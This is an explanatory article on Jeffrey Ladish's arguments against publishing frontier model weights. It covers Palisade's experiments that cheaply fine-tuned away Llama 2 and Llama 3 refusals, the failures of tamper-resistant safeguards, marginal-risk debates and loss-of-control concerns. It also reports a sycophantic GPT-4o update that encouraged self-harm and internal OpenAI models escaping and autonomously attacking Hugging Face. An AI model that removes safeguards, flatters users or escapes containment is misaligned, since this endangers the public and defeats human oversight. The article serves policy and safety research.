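# Jeffrey Ladish on releasing the weights of frontier AI models

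## Who is Jeffrey Ladish, and what has Ladish said about Meta's Llama releases?

Jeffrey Ladish is a computer security specialist who directs Palisade Research, a US nonprofit that studies how well AI systems can hack and deceive, and how much people can control the most advanced ones. Since March 2023 he has criticised Meta for releasing the weights of its Llama language models. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training. Ladish's objection is based on the fact that anyone who has them can run and alter the model without permission from the company that trained it.

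Ladish has spent most of his career in security. Through his own consultancy, Gordian, he helped build the information security programme at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, an April 2024 podcast interview, he told Daniel Filan that the security team there had two members when he joined and thirty by the time of the interview. He also spent a year or two on biosecurity policy at Stanford. He assisted Megan Palmer's group there in research on managing dual-use technologies, which can do harm as well as good, according to his Stanford profile page, *Jeffrey Ladish*. He has mentored in MATS, a fellowship that pairs junior AI safety researchers with senior ones, and he began his experiments on Meta's models there in the summer of 2023.

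### What a developer gives up with the weights

A language model's weights are numbers stored in a file. The first LLaMA download was 219 gigabytes, according to gHacks' *Brace for impact*. The public radio station WYSU (2026) compares the weights to knobs and dials in a machine, which set how the model processes information. The developer trains the model by having it predict each next fragment of a word in enormous quantities of text, automatically adjusting the weights slightly after each prediction to improve the next one.

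This first stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions of the same sort. To make a chatbot, the developer trains the base model further on a smaller set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. Some examples show questions with helpful answers, which teach the model to follow instructions. Others show harmful requests with polite refusals. Developers usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and the training shifts the model towards the ones they prefer. The part of this work that teaches refusal is called safety fine-tuning. Its effects are stored in the same file of numbers as everything else the model has learned, and no separate lock or filter comes with that file.

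With a closed model, the weights never leave the developer. OpenAI offered GPT-3 and ChatGPT only through its own interfaces, and The Decoder pointed out at the time of the LLaMA leak that this let the company control how people used them and add filters against violent or sexual content. Because every request passes through the developer's machines, staff can watch for abuse and ban the accounts responsible. If users find wording that gets around the model's refusals, as they regularly do, the developer can patch the model for everyone at once or, in the worst case, switch it off.

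None of this works on a copy that somebody else runs. The requests stay on that person's hardware, where the developer cannot see them. A licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer has no good way to find out who is breaking it. Releasing a safer version later does not change the copies people have already downloaded. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of risk after a release of weights as irreversible, and that narrow claim is hard to dispute.

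Ladish, who had the job of protecting model weights at Anthropic, contrasted them with the plans for the F-35 fighter in a conversation with Filan. Spies who stole the plans learned a lot, he said, but could not 3D-print an aircraft from them, because so much of the manufacturing depends on know-how that plans don't record. Model weights are an unusual asset because anyone with the computers to run them can use them immediately.

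People want open weights for the same freedom that makes them useful to dishonest users. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, says openly available weights help poorer institutions take part in AI research, weaken the hold of a few large developers on the market, and let people use a model without giving their data to another company.

### The leak of LLaMA 1

Meta at first offered the weights of LLaMA only to researchers at universities, government agencies and nongovernmental organisations. LLaMA, released on 24 February 2023, was a set of four base models with up to 65 billion parameters (learned numbers). Applicants had to request access, which Meta granted case by case, and accept a noncommercial licence. On 3 March a user of the web forum 4chan posted a torrent of the whole package. Torrents let downloaders share pieces of a file with one another, so there is no central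 copy to delete. Other users soon put the models on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where programmers share code and models, and Meta filed takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an account of the leak from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Ladish responded on Twitter, remarking on how fast the leak had come and writing, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts." (Phishing is the use of fake messages to trick people out of passwords or money.) He added, "Open sourcing these models was a terrible idea," a line the press picked up, including The Verge in *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*.

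Ladish used the term "open sourcing" loosely. In software, it means that anyone may use, change and pass on the code, which Meta had not allowed. LLaMA 1 did not have open weights either, since Meta had not published them for anyone to download. Many others used the term loosely too, including The Verge, whose article called LLaMA an open-source package that people could request access to. But the wording blurs what Ladish was blaming Meta for, because Meta had tried to restrict the model and someone had broken the restriction. Joelle Pineau, then managing director of Meta AI, said in the company's statement, "Some have tried to circumvent the approval process."

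Ladish gave a more exact account in 2024, when he told Filan that Meta had opened the model to thousands of researchers and that it was "pretty predictable" that one of them would pass it on. He thought Meta had probably known this and gone ahead anyway. On this view, an approval process that admits so many people does little more than briefly delay a public release. Ladish was speaking a year after the leak, when it was easy to call predictable. But the US senator Josh Hawley (2023) had also called it regrettable but predictable in a letter to Meta in June 2023, and complained that the model was now available to anyone in the world "without monitoring or oversight".

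Stella Biderman, who directed the nonprofit research lab EleutherAI, drew a different lesson. She told The Verge that the people at fault were those who failed to respect a good-faith attempt to share technology, and that the likely result was less trust between companies and academics and fewer releases. The two readings can both be right about the facts, but they differ on whether a developer should plan for bad faith. Someone trained in security will say that it must, because a control that depends on thousands of strangers behaving well offers little protection.

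The tweet does not mention safeguards. There was little to say about them, because Meta had released only base models, which had no safety fine-tuning to remove. In March 2023, Ladish feared only that a capable text generator had spread beyond Meta's control. He later became known for claiming that anyone who holds a model's weights can undo the developer's safety training, but that claim required a model with safety training worth undoing.

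A raw base model was not a ready tool for swindlers either. The Verge reported that LLaMA would do very little for the average internet user because it took technical skill to set up and nobody had tuned it for conversation. Biderman named computing power as the main obstacle. Some of these obstacles shrank within weeks. *Runaway LLaMA* describes one user who ran the largest model on a single data-centre chip, and the programmer Simon Willison, who got the 13-billion-parameter version working on a laptop. Another engineer, Alfredo Ortega, turned that version into a chatbot, which users prompted to produce hate speech. Ortega said he had downloaded his copy legitimately, so his chatbot did not depend on the leak.

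### Did the spam and phishing arrive?

The prediction has proved hard to check. The Verge presented it alongside a blog post by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, who wrote that people had long warned of a wave of malicious use of language models and that "there don't seem to be any documented cases". That was a fair point against earlier warnings, but not against a forecast that was only days old. Kapoor and Narayanan also excluded websites overrun by AI spam, reasoning that the spam was not meant to harm anyone, though a reader of Ladish's tweet might well have counted them.

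In April 2024 Ladish was still predicting that people would build systems to look up each target on the internet, write a tailored message, and send such messages in great numbers. He thought this would make them a lot of money. In the same conversation he observed that ChatGPT, a closed model, would already write a phishing email if the user did not call it one. This makes the tweet even harder to test, because a surge in machine-written fraud could come from closed models without any contribution from Meta's releases.

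Researchers who look directly for misuse of open models again have trouble seeing it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that oversight depends on users being open about what they do, and that those with bad intentions will not be. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying open models running on internet-accessible computers. Carrier Management (2026) reported that variants of Llama and Google's Gemma made up a significant portion of what they found, and that the researchers warned that hackers could direct such machines to send spam or write phishing messages. The warning is about what hackers could do, and it gives no figure for messages sent or victims deceived. On this evidence, the 2023 forecast was reasonable, but nobody can yet say whether LLaMA has made it come true.

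### Llama 2 and the request to Meta

After the leak, Meta said it would continue its open research, as Andrea Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*. In July 2023 it released Llama 2, this time with weights that the general public could download. The release included Llama 2-Chat, versions tuned for conversation and trained to refuse harmful requests.

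That summer, Ladish was supervising two MATS fellows, Simon Lermen and Pranav Gade. The group wanted to know whether someone with a model's weights could cheaply reverse its safety fine-tuning while keeping its ability to follow instructions. Ladish said most researchers assumed this was possible, but he knew of nobody who had tested it. For lack of a better model, the group had started with Alpaca, a version of LLaMA 1 that a Stanford team had trained to follow instructions and refuse some requests. They were still working with it when Llama 2 came out, and Ladish remembered thinking, "I know what we're doing now."

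Llama 2 made a far better test because Meta had tried hard to make it safe. Ladish recalled Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promising to put safety first with the model, and he credited the Llama team with a huge amount of work on the safety fine-tuning. "I think they did a pretty decent job," he told Filan. That strengthens his case, because if Meta had been careless, stripping the safeguards would have shown only that those safeguards were poor, and Meta could have fixed that by training the next model better.

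It led to two papers in October 2023. One, written with Gade, covered a mid-sized model. The other, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023), covered the largest and reported that less than $200 was enough to remove nearly all of its refusals. The post announcing it, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, opened with a summary in which the team encouraged Meta "to reconsider their policy of publicly releasing their powerful models".

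This joint statement was milder than the tweet. It asked Meta to change its policy but did not name the level of capability at which Meta should stop releasing weights. It also complained that Meta's paper on Llama 2 described safety training and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, but did not discuss the possibility that somebody would fine-tune the published model to undo the safety training. Meta had meanwhile released Code Llama, a programming model that the team thought could probably speed up hacking, and they expected it to release increasingly strong models. They granted that public weights let outsiders do some safety research they could not otherwise do, but concluded that the harm of future releases would outweigh this benefit.

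The technology critic Tristan Harris raised the work with Zuckerberg at a forum on AI held by Senator Chuck Schumer. According to Ladish, Zuckerberg answered that people could already find such material on the internet. Ladish agreed that this was true for the models available then, but he wanted to talk about future ones.

Ladish had not expected the experiments to surprise specialists. He told Filan that he wanted to make a basic property of these systems publicly clear, since he suspected that most policymakers did not know about it. Friends of the team showed the results to people in the Senate and the White House. Some congressional staff already understood the point, but Ladish said others were astonished that anyone could remove the guardrails at all, and then that it cost so little.

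## Why does Ladish hold that safeguards cannot be kept once weights are published?

Ladish argues that anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, just as the developer did, and teach it to stop refusing harmful requests. The model would still have the knowledge and skills to help with them, because it gains those in pre-training, the stage that produces the base model, and the safety fine-tuning that comes later does not remove them.

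Nobody disputes that people with the weights can train the model further. The argument also depends on two claims that could have turned out false. The first is that safety training suppresses abilities without destroying them. The second is that undoing this training is cheap and leaves the model about as capable as before. If undoing it had cost millions of dollars or ruined the model, few people could have taken advantage of this, and Meta's safeguards would have offered considerable protection even on a published model. The two papers Ladish co-wrote in October 2023 tested the second claim directly, and their results are also relevant to the first.

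### The Llama 2 experiments

In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) undid the safety training of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for less than $200 of computing. Meta had hired more than 350 people for the first stage of that training alone. At the same hourly price for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run language models, the team estimated that pre-training the model cost about $553,000. Creating the model's abilities therefore cost more than 2,700 times as much as removing its safeguards.

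The team measured refusal by giving harmful requests to the original and altered models and counting how many each declined. On AdvBench, an existing set of 520 such requests, the original model declined 99% and the altered model 2%. When each model had three attempts at every request, the altered model refused none. But the team thought AdvBench was a poor test, because 24 of its requests were variations on how to build a bomb and it hardly covered biological weapons. They also counted refusals by searching the answers for stock phrases such as "I cannot", which misses refusals worded differently.

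So they wrote their own test, RefusalBench, with 783 requests in seven categories ranging from hate speech to weapons. Three contractors judged the answers without knowing which model had written them, and disagreed in only 3% of cases. By their count, the altered model complied with about 99.5% of requests in most categories and 90% of those for hate speech. Because a model can seem to comply while answering a milder question, one evaluator also rated how useful each answer was, and placed the altered model between moderately and very helpful. The altered model did slightly worse than the original on most of eight standard tests of general ability and slightly better on one.

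Lermen and colleagues then showed that a larger model was no safer. They used LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added numbers instead of all the weights. With one GPU and less than $200 per model, they removed the safeguards from the versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The altered 70-billion-parameter model refused 5 of the 520 AdvBench requests. On RefusalBench, the phrase search counted 3 refusals in 783 requests, and a person who read every answer found one more. The model's score went from 62% to 63% on MMLU, a set of exam questions from dozens of subjects, and from 82% to 83% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Changes this small show only that the model kept its general ability.

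The phrase search found 618 refusals (79%) by the original 70-billion-parameter model on RefusalBench. It probably missed some, since the human judges in the BadLlama experiment found that the original 13-billion-parameter model refused almost everything. Even if 79% is right, the drop in refusals is very large.

Other programmers had already made unguarded versions of Llama 2 without stripping the chat model. They took the base models, which Meta had also published, and trained them to follow instructions using examples that contained no refusals. Gade and colleagues compared their model with the highest-ranked of these "uncensored" versions of the same size, which complied with 60 to 80% of requests in each RefusalBench category. Their own model did better because it kept the polish of the Meta chatbot it started from.

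Ladish's team withheld its training data and exact method, so outsiders could not repeat the experiments exactly. But the team's report is not the only evidence for the result. Filan counted at least three papers from that October that did basically the same thing, and the other groups needed far fewer examples.

Palisade returned to the subject in July 2024 with *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024), which Ladish did not co-author. Volkov reported removing the safety fine-tuning from Meta's Llama 3 on a single GPU, in one minute for the 8-billion-parameter model and 30 minutes for the 70-billion-parameter one. In a short project summary, Volkov says the cost fell from $200 to nothing. This slightly overstates the progress, because the free run used the 8-billion-parameter model and the earlier figure was for a larger one. Comparing the 70-billion-parameter models of the two generations is fairer,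 and the cost for those fell from just under $200 to less than $2.50. The work also needs doing only once, since according to Volkov the result fits in a file of under 100 megabytes that other people can add to their own copies of the model.

All these experiments show whether a model tries to answer much better than they show whether the answer is any good. Volkov warns that a model that never refuses may still be writing gibberish, and judged the harmful answers in *Badllama 3* only by eye. The 2023 helpfulness ratings came from one person who read the answers but could not find out whether instructions for a weapon would work. The exam-style tests would reveal a general loss of knowledge, but not errors on the dangerous subjects. RefusalBench has 783 requests, but many are similar because GPT-4 wrote about ten variants of each request the team had drafted. The experiments establish that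 cheap training removes refusal and leaves general ability intact, but not how much harm the resulting model could do.

### Why refusal is easier to remove than to teach

A few minutes of training can undo months of safety work by hundreds of people. Ladish told Filan in 2024 that this happens because safety training does not delete what a model has already learned from predicting internet text, which includes many examples of people behaving badly. "It's not unlearning," he said. The model learns only to hold back in certain circumstances, and a few examples of answering in those circumstances are enough to bring the old behaviour back.

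Filan objected that if refusal is such a shallow habit, it should be as easy to teach as to remove, because the model does not have to forget anything to learn it. Ladish replied that perhaps refusal is "shallow over a pretty large surface area". Models that refuse a request in English have answered it in Swahili, or when the user drew the words in keyboard characters, because their safety training had not covered those cases. A developer has to teach refusal across every language and format a user might try.

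This explains why teaching refusal is laborious, but not why removing it is so easy. Removal doesn't require training on the same wide range of requests, because a model trained to comply with some also stops refusing others. Filan asked about a user who wants help with something he knows nothing about, and so can write training examples only on other subjects. Ladish answered that willingness carries over. He said that the team's training data did not mention anthrax, and that the altered model would explain how to make it anyway. He then called the example hypothetical, but said he was very confident that he could produce many real ones. Nobody can check this against the training data, which is unpublished, but it is hard to see how else the model could have complied with nearly all of RefusalBench's varied requests.

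Ladish guessed that the new training disables the refusal habit as a whole and adds nothing. He said, "I don't have a good mechanistic understanding of exactly how this works," and hoped that researchers who study the inner workings of models would tell him whether he was right. Jain and colleagues had already found supporting evidence in 2023. They concluded that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top, so a little more training revives capabilities that seemed lost.

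Ladish also concluded that if so little training can undo a model's good behaviour, the behaviour was never deeply part of the model. He therefore doubts that fine-tuning will be enough to align an AI system as capable as a human.

### Attempts to make safeguards last

The obvious reply to Ladish is to train a model so that its safeguards survive further training, and several groups have tried. The best-known attempt is TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) said in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that it could withstand hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has seen a batch of examples. TAR and a rival method, RepNoise, both scramble a model's internal representations of harmful material in the hope that later training cannot recover the material.

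Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested both methods on the protected models that the inventors had released, using only the kinds of attack that the inventors said the models could resist. They repeated RepNoise's own evaluation with one change, shuffling the training examples at random. In the worst of five runs, the protected model was almost as harmful as an unprotected one. TAR also failed when they let randomness vary between runs, and other small changes to the tests weakened both defences. They also found that information a model had supposedly "unlearned" was often easy to recover.

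Two failures do not prove that lasting safeguards are impossible, and Qi and colleagues say that these methods may still make attacks harder in some cases. They advise making narrower claims, and give the example of safes, some of which are certified to withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. That rating is useful because the delay may give a guard time to arrive. But nobody will interrupt someone who has downloaded a model, and that person can try as often as they like and needs to succeed only once.

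By 2026 specialists had largely accepted that safeguards cannot be kept once weights are published. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can at best make the work onerous. The paper's 22 authors include a researcher at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, so the view is not limited to people who want fewer releases. In tests by outside teams, the best defences have lasted several hundred fine-tuning steps. Removing safeguards was still easy in 2026, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that even a model that resisted all further training would not be secure, because people who run it themselves have easier ways around its safeguards.

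Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* that the problem grows as models become more capable. At FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, they compared Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters before and after removing the safeguards. They scored each model by multiplying the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology it answered correctly by the share of dangerous requests it complied with. For example, a hypothetical model that answers 70% of the questions correctly and complies with 10% of the requests scores 0.07. If it complies with 90% after the safeguards are removed, it scores 0.63. They call the difference between the two scores the safety gap.

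The gap grew with size because the larger models contained more knowledge and would provide it once the safeguards were removed. A stronger model therefore gives an attacker more for the same effort. The measurement is rough because it uses small sets of questions and two ways of removing safeguards. Multiple-choice scores also exaggerate knowledge. On the full biology test that the questions came from, picking the longest answer each time gets 46% right, so some of the rise may reflect better test-taking. Still, larger models very likely do contain more knowledge of biology.

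### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

All these defences apply after the model has learned the dangerous material, which is the first step in Ladish's argument. A more promising approach is to keep the model from learning it. Lermen and colleagues thought this approach flawed in 2023, because the knowledge needed for hacking or biological research can be harmless or harmful depending on the setting. Ladish acknowledged in 2024 that some developers were doing safety work during pre-training, but he thought nearly all of it still came afterwards.

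*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for the approach. The original idea came from Stella Biderman, the EleutherAI director who had disagreed with Ladish's side about the lesson of the LLaMA leak. The team trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing documents related to biological threats from the training text for some of them. The strictest filtering removed about 8% of all documents. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but no better than chance on the harder of two tests of threat-related biology. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on relevant scientific papers, more than ten times as many as the best safeguards added after pre-training.

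With BadLlama, examples of compliance on some subjects made the model comply on others as well, because the knowledge was already in the weights. A filtered model lacks that knowledge, so an attacker must find it and teach it to the model. That could be expensive. The biology test and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 in total, and they contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. But Casper and colleagues estimate that, once somebody has the data, an attack of 10,000 steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They do not know how much of an obstacle getting the data would be.

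A more basic weakness of filtering is that the model can still use what it reads if the user pastes in a paper that contains the answer or connects the model to a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second defence helped with this, but none of their models withstood supplied documents and further training together. Their models were small, less capable than others of their size, and answered only multiple-choice questions. Results from larger models are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, the open-weight model family that OpenAI released in 2025.

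Filtering also doesn't work for every kind of harm. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it can suppress precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. No filter could stop a model from writing phishing emails without also stopping it from writing ordinary ones. Hacking is less clear, since attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues list it as an open question. The first step of Ladish's argument therefore needs a qualification, because a developer can keep some specialised knowledge out of a published model. The step still holds for fraud and harassment, and probably for much of hacking.

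### What remains different about closed models

Closed models are not secure either. Users get around their refusals with specially worded prompts called jailbreaks. Some developers also sell a fine-tuning service. The customer supplies examples, and the developer trains a private version of the model without handing over the weights. Ladish recalled research on one of OpenAI's closed models in which fine-tuning on just five examples noticeably lowered the refusal rate, though the model still refused most of the time. Qi and colleagues add that developers can find it hard to spot customers who use fine-tuning services to remove safeguards.

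But jailbreaks are less dependable than retraining. When Lermen and colleagues tried a simple jailbreak on the original Llama 2-Chat models, the models still refused 30 to 50% of AdvBench requests, while the retrained versions refused none. More importantly, the developer of a closed model can act after something goes wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

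A developer has this advantage only while it keeps the weights private. Ladish's argument applies equally to stolen and published weights, and in 2024 he told Filan that even some criminal groups might be able to break into the leading AI companies.

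## How much danger do open weights add, and what do open-source advocates reply?

A model whose safeguards anyone can strip is dangerous to publish only if the stripped model can help someone do serious harm, and help more than whatever that person could already use. Showing that safeguards can be removed does not show this, though a 2023 study of Llama 2 illustrates how easily the two claims are confused. Gopal and colleagues, at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, cheaply removed the safeguards from the 70-billion-parameter model, after which it would answer questions about obtaining the 1918 influenza virus. They then held a hackathon in which people had one hour to get the model to lead them through the whole process. The study is good evidence that safeguards can be removed, but the hackathon proves little about how much danger the model adds, because no comparison group tried the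 same task without it.

Ladish's experiments had no such comparison either, and he did not present the altered Llama 2 as a serious weapon. He told Filan in April 2024 that it would answer any question, but that "it's just not that smart", so it was not much help with a lot of things.

### Marginal risk

Filan raised a common criticism of this kind of research, that the people doing it seldom check whether they could have found the same answer on Google. Ladish agreed, saying there is basically no difference if something takes five seconds to find with Google and two with Llama. He praised a recent Stanford position paper for making this point. The paper was almost certainly *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024). It defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk to society from deliberate misuse, beyond what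 closed models or older technologies such as web search already allow.

Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that past studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk of most of them. The paper's 25 authors include Arvind Narayanan, Stella Biderman and Meta's Joelle Pineau, who all commented on the LLaMA leak a year earlier. Kapoor and colleagues agree with Ladish that users can fine-tune away a published model's safeguards, but dispute that this shows the model is dangerous.

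That objection is sound, but a lack of evidence about a risk does not show that the risk is low. Developers cannot withdraw published weights, so they cannot act on evidence of danger that arrives after release. Ladish's side can reasonably ask for the comparison beforehand. But it cannot treat every gap in the evidence as a reason to withhold a model, because withholding also has drawbacks. Kapoor and colleagues list some, such as the loss of research that needs access to the weights, and of reproducible science when companies retire closed models.

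Ladish said his team planned to make such a comparison using "capture the flag" exercises, which involve breaking into a piece of software. They would compare the results of people working without AI, AI systems working alone, and people working with AI. He said RAND, a US research institute, was doing something similar for biology. One group gets Google and the other resources people normally have, a second group also gets the AI system, and the difference between their results is the marginal help the AI provides.

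Such tests remain uncommon. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models. Even a careful comparison at release does not show what a model can do after others fine-tune it further, and frontier models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. OpenAI did make a serious attempt before releasing gpt-oss. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the company fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it did not pose "substantially" greater danger. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and developers have no shared standard for how much added danger is too much.

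Comparing each new model only with the best one already public can also hide a growing risk. If each model gives an attacker 10% more help than the last, every release looks harmless, but after eight releases the attacker has more than twice as much help as the original model gave. A fixed baseline, such as what people could do with no language model, would show the increase.

Open weights fairly clearly add to one kind of harm, the creation of child sexual abuse images. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, says that people who make these images favour open models because the models run offline on the user's own device, with few opportunities for moderation. Neither a search engine nor a closed service with working filters is a substitute. Casper also counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards, which shows how widespread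 the practice is but not how many of the users mean harm.

### Why Ladish worries more about hacking than about biology

Ladish had worked on biosecurity policy, but he was much more confident that AI would add to hacking than to biological attacks. His first reason was that criminals already have a motive to hack, since breaking into computers, encrypting the files and selling them back to the owner is a big industry. These criminals will use AI if it is useful, and he was pretty confident that it would be. He could not predict how well it would work, and therefore how much damage it would do.

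He also thought that hacking depends almost entirely on knowledge. A hacker needs no laboratory or materials if they know where the flaw in a program is, how to exploit it and how to move from there through the network. His last reason was that an AI system trying to break into a computer gets quick, cheap feedback on whether it has succeeded, so it and its makers can improve fast. Experiments in biology are slower and cost more.

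Ladish called bioterrorism a "weird kind of threat" because there are so few bioterrorists. He thought the main thing preventing attacks was a lack of capable people who want to kill in large numbers. Language models combined with other tools might multiply the number of capable people by ten, which he said might be a big deal, but ten times a very small number could still be small. The historical record is hard to interpret because the absence of attacks could mean that they are extremely difficult or that hardly anyone has tried. Filan brought up Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. Ladish said he would have predicted a much higher death toll from a doomsday cult with that much money and that many PhDs. Sarin is a chemical weapon, but the case suggests that people with plenty of knowledge can still fail at the practical steps.

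Official concern about biology has grown since then. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* says that AI developers, in their reports, and the risk teams at the British and US government institutes now consider a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack credible. This is expert judgement about something that has not happened yet, so it gives better grounds for taking the risk seriously than for estimating its size.

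In March 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in AI as Normal Technology's *The LLaMA is out of the bag* that technical expertise is not a bottleneck for cybercriminals. They also argued that the cost of writing false or fraudulent messages was already very low. They suggested that a spammer's difficulty is finding the tiny fraction of people who will fall for the scam, and that a language model doesn't solve this by writing more messages. They were responding to the general alarm about the leak, did not mention Ladish, and took no position on whether companies should publish weights.

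Part of that argument soon weakened. They had cited a theory that Nigerian scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. In an update, they reported that Jenna Burrell had objected to the theory, having found no support for it in years of research on the ground. Ladish partly accepted the point about expertise. Asked in 2024 whether knowledge was the bottleneck for phishing, he said that one could always have hired people to research the targets and write the messages. Apart from imitating voices, AI mostly made it cheaper to do this to many people at once. A gang that can already buy all the skill it needs gains little from this, but a fraud that used to be worth attempting only against rich victims may become worth attempting against everyone.

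The two sides also agreed on where the greater danger lay. Kapoor and Narayanan thought personalised conversation, more than text that is cheap to produce, was probably the biggest threat from language models in fraud and disinformation. Ladish likewise said the interesting question was whether a model could keep up an exchange that builds trust with its target. Kapoor and Narayanan said it would count against open release if malware written with language models turned up in real attacks, or if open models enabled more of this misuse than ChatGPT already did.

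### Attack and defence

AI systems have since broken into real companies. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its infrastructure, and days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). The attack supports Ladish's confidence about hacking, but it does not show that open weights add danger, because OpenAI had not released the models and had failed to contain them.

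Casper said in November 2025 that open models with frontier capabilities were arriving every few weeks and were only "a few months behind" the closed ones. If that gap holds for hacking, an ability that appears in a closed model will be available a few months later to anyone who can download an open model and remove its refusals. Defenders can use those months to look for weak points with the closed model.

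It is less certain whether they can use the time well. When asked how AI would change the balance between attack and defence, Ladish said, "I don't think we know." He expected AI to be very useful to defenders, but flaws still have to be fixed after they are found. In his first job as a security engineer, he helped scan thousands of computers for known flaws, rank them, and pass the most urgent to the engineers responsible. The work was laborious even though every flaw already had a patch, because changing one program on a company network can break another. He thought Google and Apple would automate this work well, but that many makers of cheap internet-connected devices would be slow to do so and would suffer for it.

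Mark Zuckerberg was more optimistic in the manifesto he published with new Llama models in July 2024. According to Time, he argued that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions with more computing power will be able to check bad actors who have less. This addresses the worry about small criminals, and it is plausible where the defender is a big company that patches quickly. But more computing power does not help much when millions of neglected machines are slow to get updates. Andrea Miotti, who directs the campaign group Control AI, objected that an attacker needs to get lucky only once, and that a virus can spread in days while a treatment takes years to deploy. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute added that some large actors are authoritarian states, and that countries with weak institutions would struggle to defend themselves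 at all.

Other advocates question why attacks should be stopped at the model. On a Lawfare podcast in May 2025, Ben Brooks said the case for caution rests on the assumption that restricting models is the main, and perhaps the only, effective protection against the worst risks. Kapoor and Narayanan had similarly argued about spam that giving people the knowledge and tools to protect themselves was less brittle than trying to limit supply. This argument is much less reassuring for a pandemic than for fraud. Ladish would not reject it for fraud, where he expected people to start verifying who had sent a message instead of judging it by its wording.

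Some developers of open models now take a middle position. Thinking Machines Lab, which has published the weights of its Inkling models, accepts in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that misuse is a real risk and that release cannot be undone. It proposes widening access in stages and checking whether the surrounding defences are ready as well as whether the model is safe. This approach fits the evidence on patching better than the general claim that openness favours defenders. However, a staged release helps only if the developer is willing to stop at an early stage.

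### Systems that improve themselves

Ladish thought the discussion of misuse missed what mattered most. He told Filan that if companies keep releasing the weights of ever stronger models, someone may eventually build on them to make a system that acts on its own and improves itself. They might use a released model as a component, or study it to learn how to build their own. People could then lose control of the resulting system. He called the Stanford paper great but said that it does not mention this possibility, and that "if you leave out that part, you're leaving out the most important part". The omission follows from the definition Kapoor and colleagues chose, which counts only deliberate misuse and so excludes accidents, however large.

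Ladish also described why someone might remove safeguards without wanting to hurt anyone. He imagined a future developer that has made a powerful system mostly safe but less capable as a result. A competitor that has fallen behind then gets the weights, either because the developer published them or by stealing them, and can immediately have a more powerful tool by removing the safeguards. Ladish called this a very specific story and doubted one of its premises, since he did not expect fine-tuning to make such a system safe in the first place. Even without that premise, competitors would have the same incentive to remove any safeguard that slows a system down.

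The post *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* makes a parallel argument. Most research on keeping AI under control assumes that the organisation running the system has at least some interest in controlling it. A developer that publishes weights cannot guarantee this, because it cannot choose who will run them. The writer nevertheless calls open-source software one of humanity's most valuable public goods and does not support regulating open-source AI today.

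Ladish himself raised the main difficulty with his argument. The leading companies have better models and more computers, so they would be expected to build such a system before anyone built it from published weights. If they did, the open release would make little difference. A later part of the conversation suggests his answer. He thought safety might require a long period in which the leaders have extremely powerful models and choose not to make them stronger. A competitor a few months behind, with no intention of stopping, would then decide the outcome. The argument from self-improvement is therefore stronger if the leading developers slow down than if they all race ahead.

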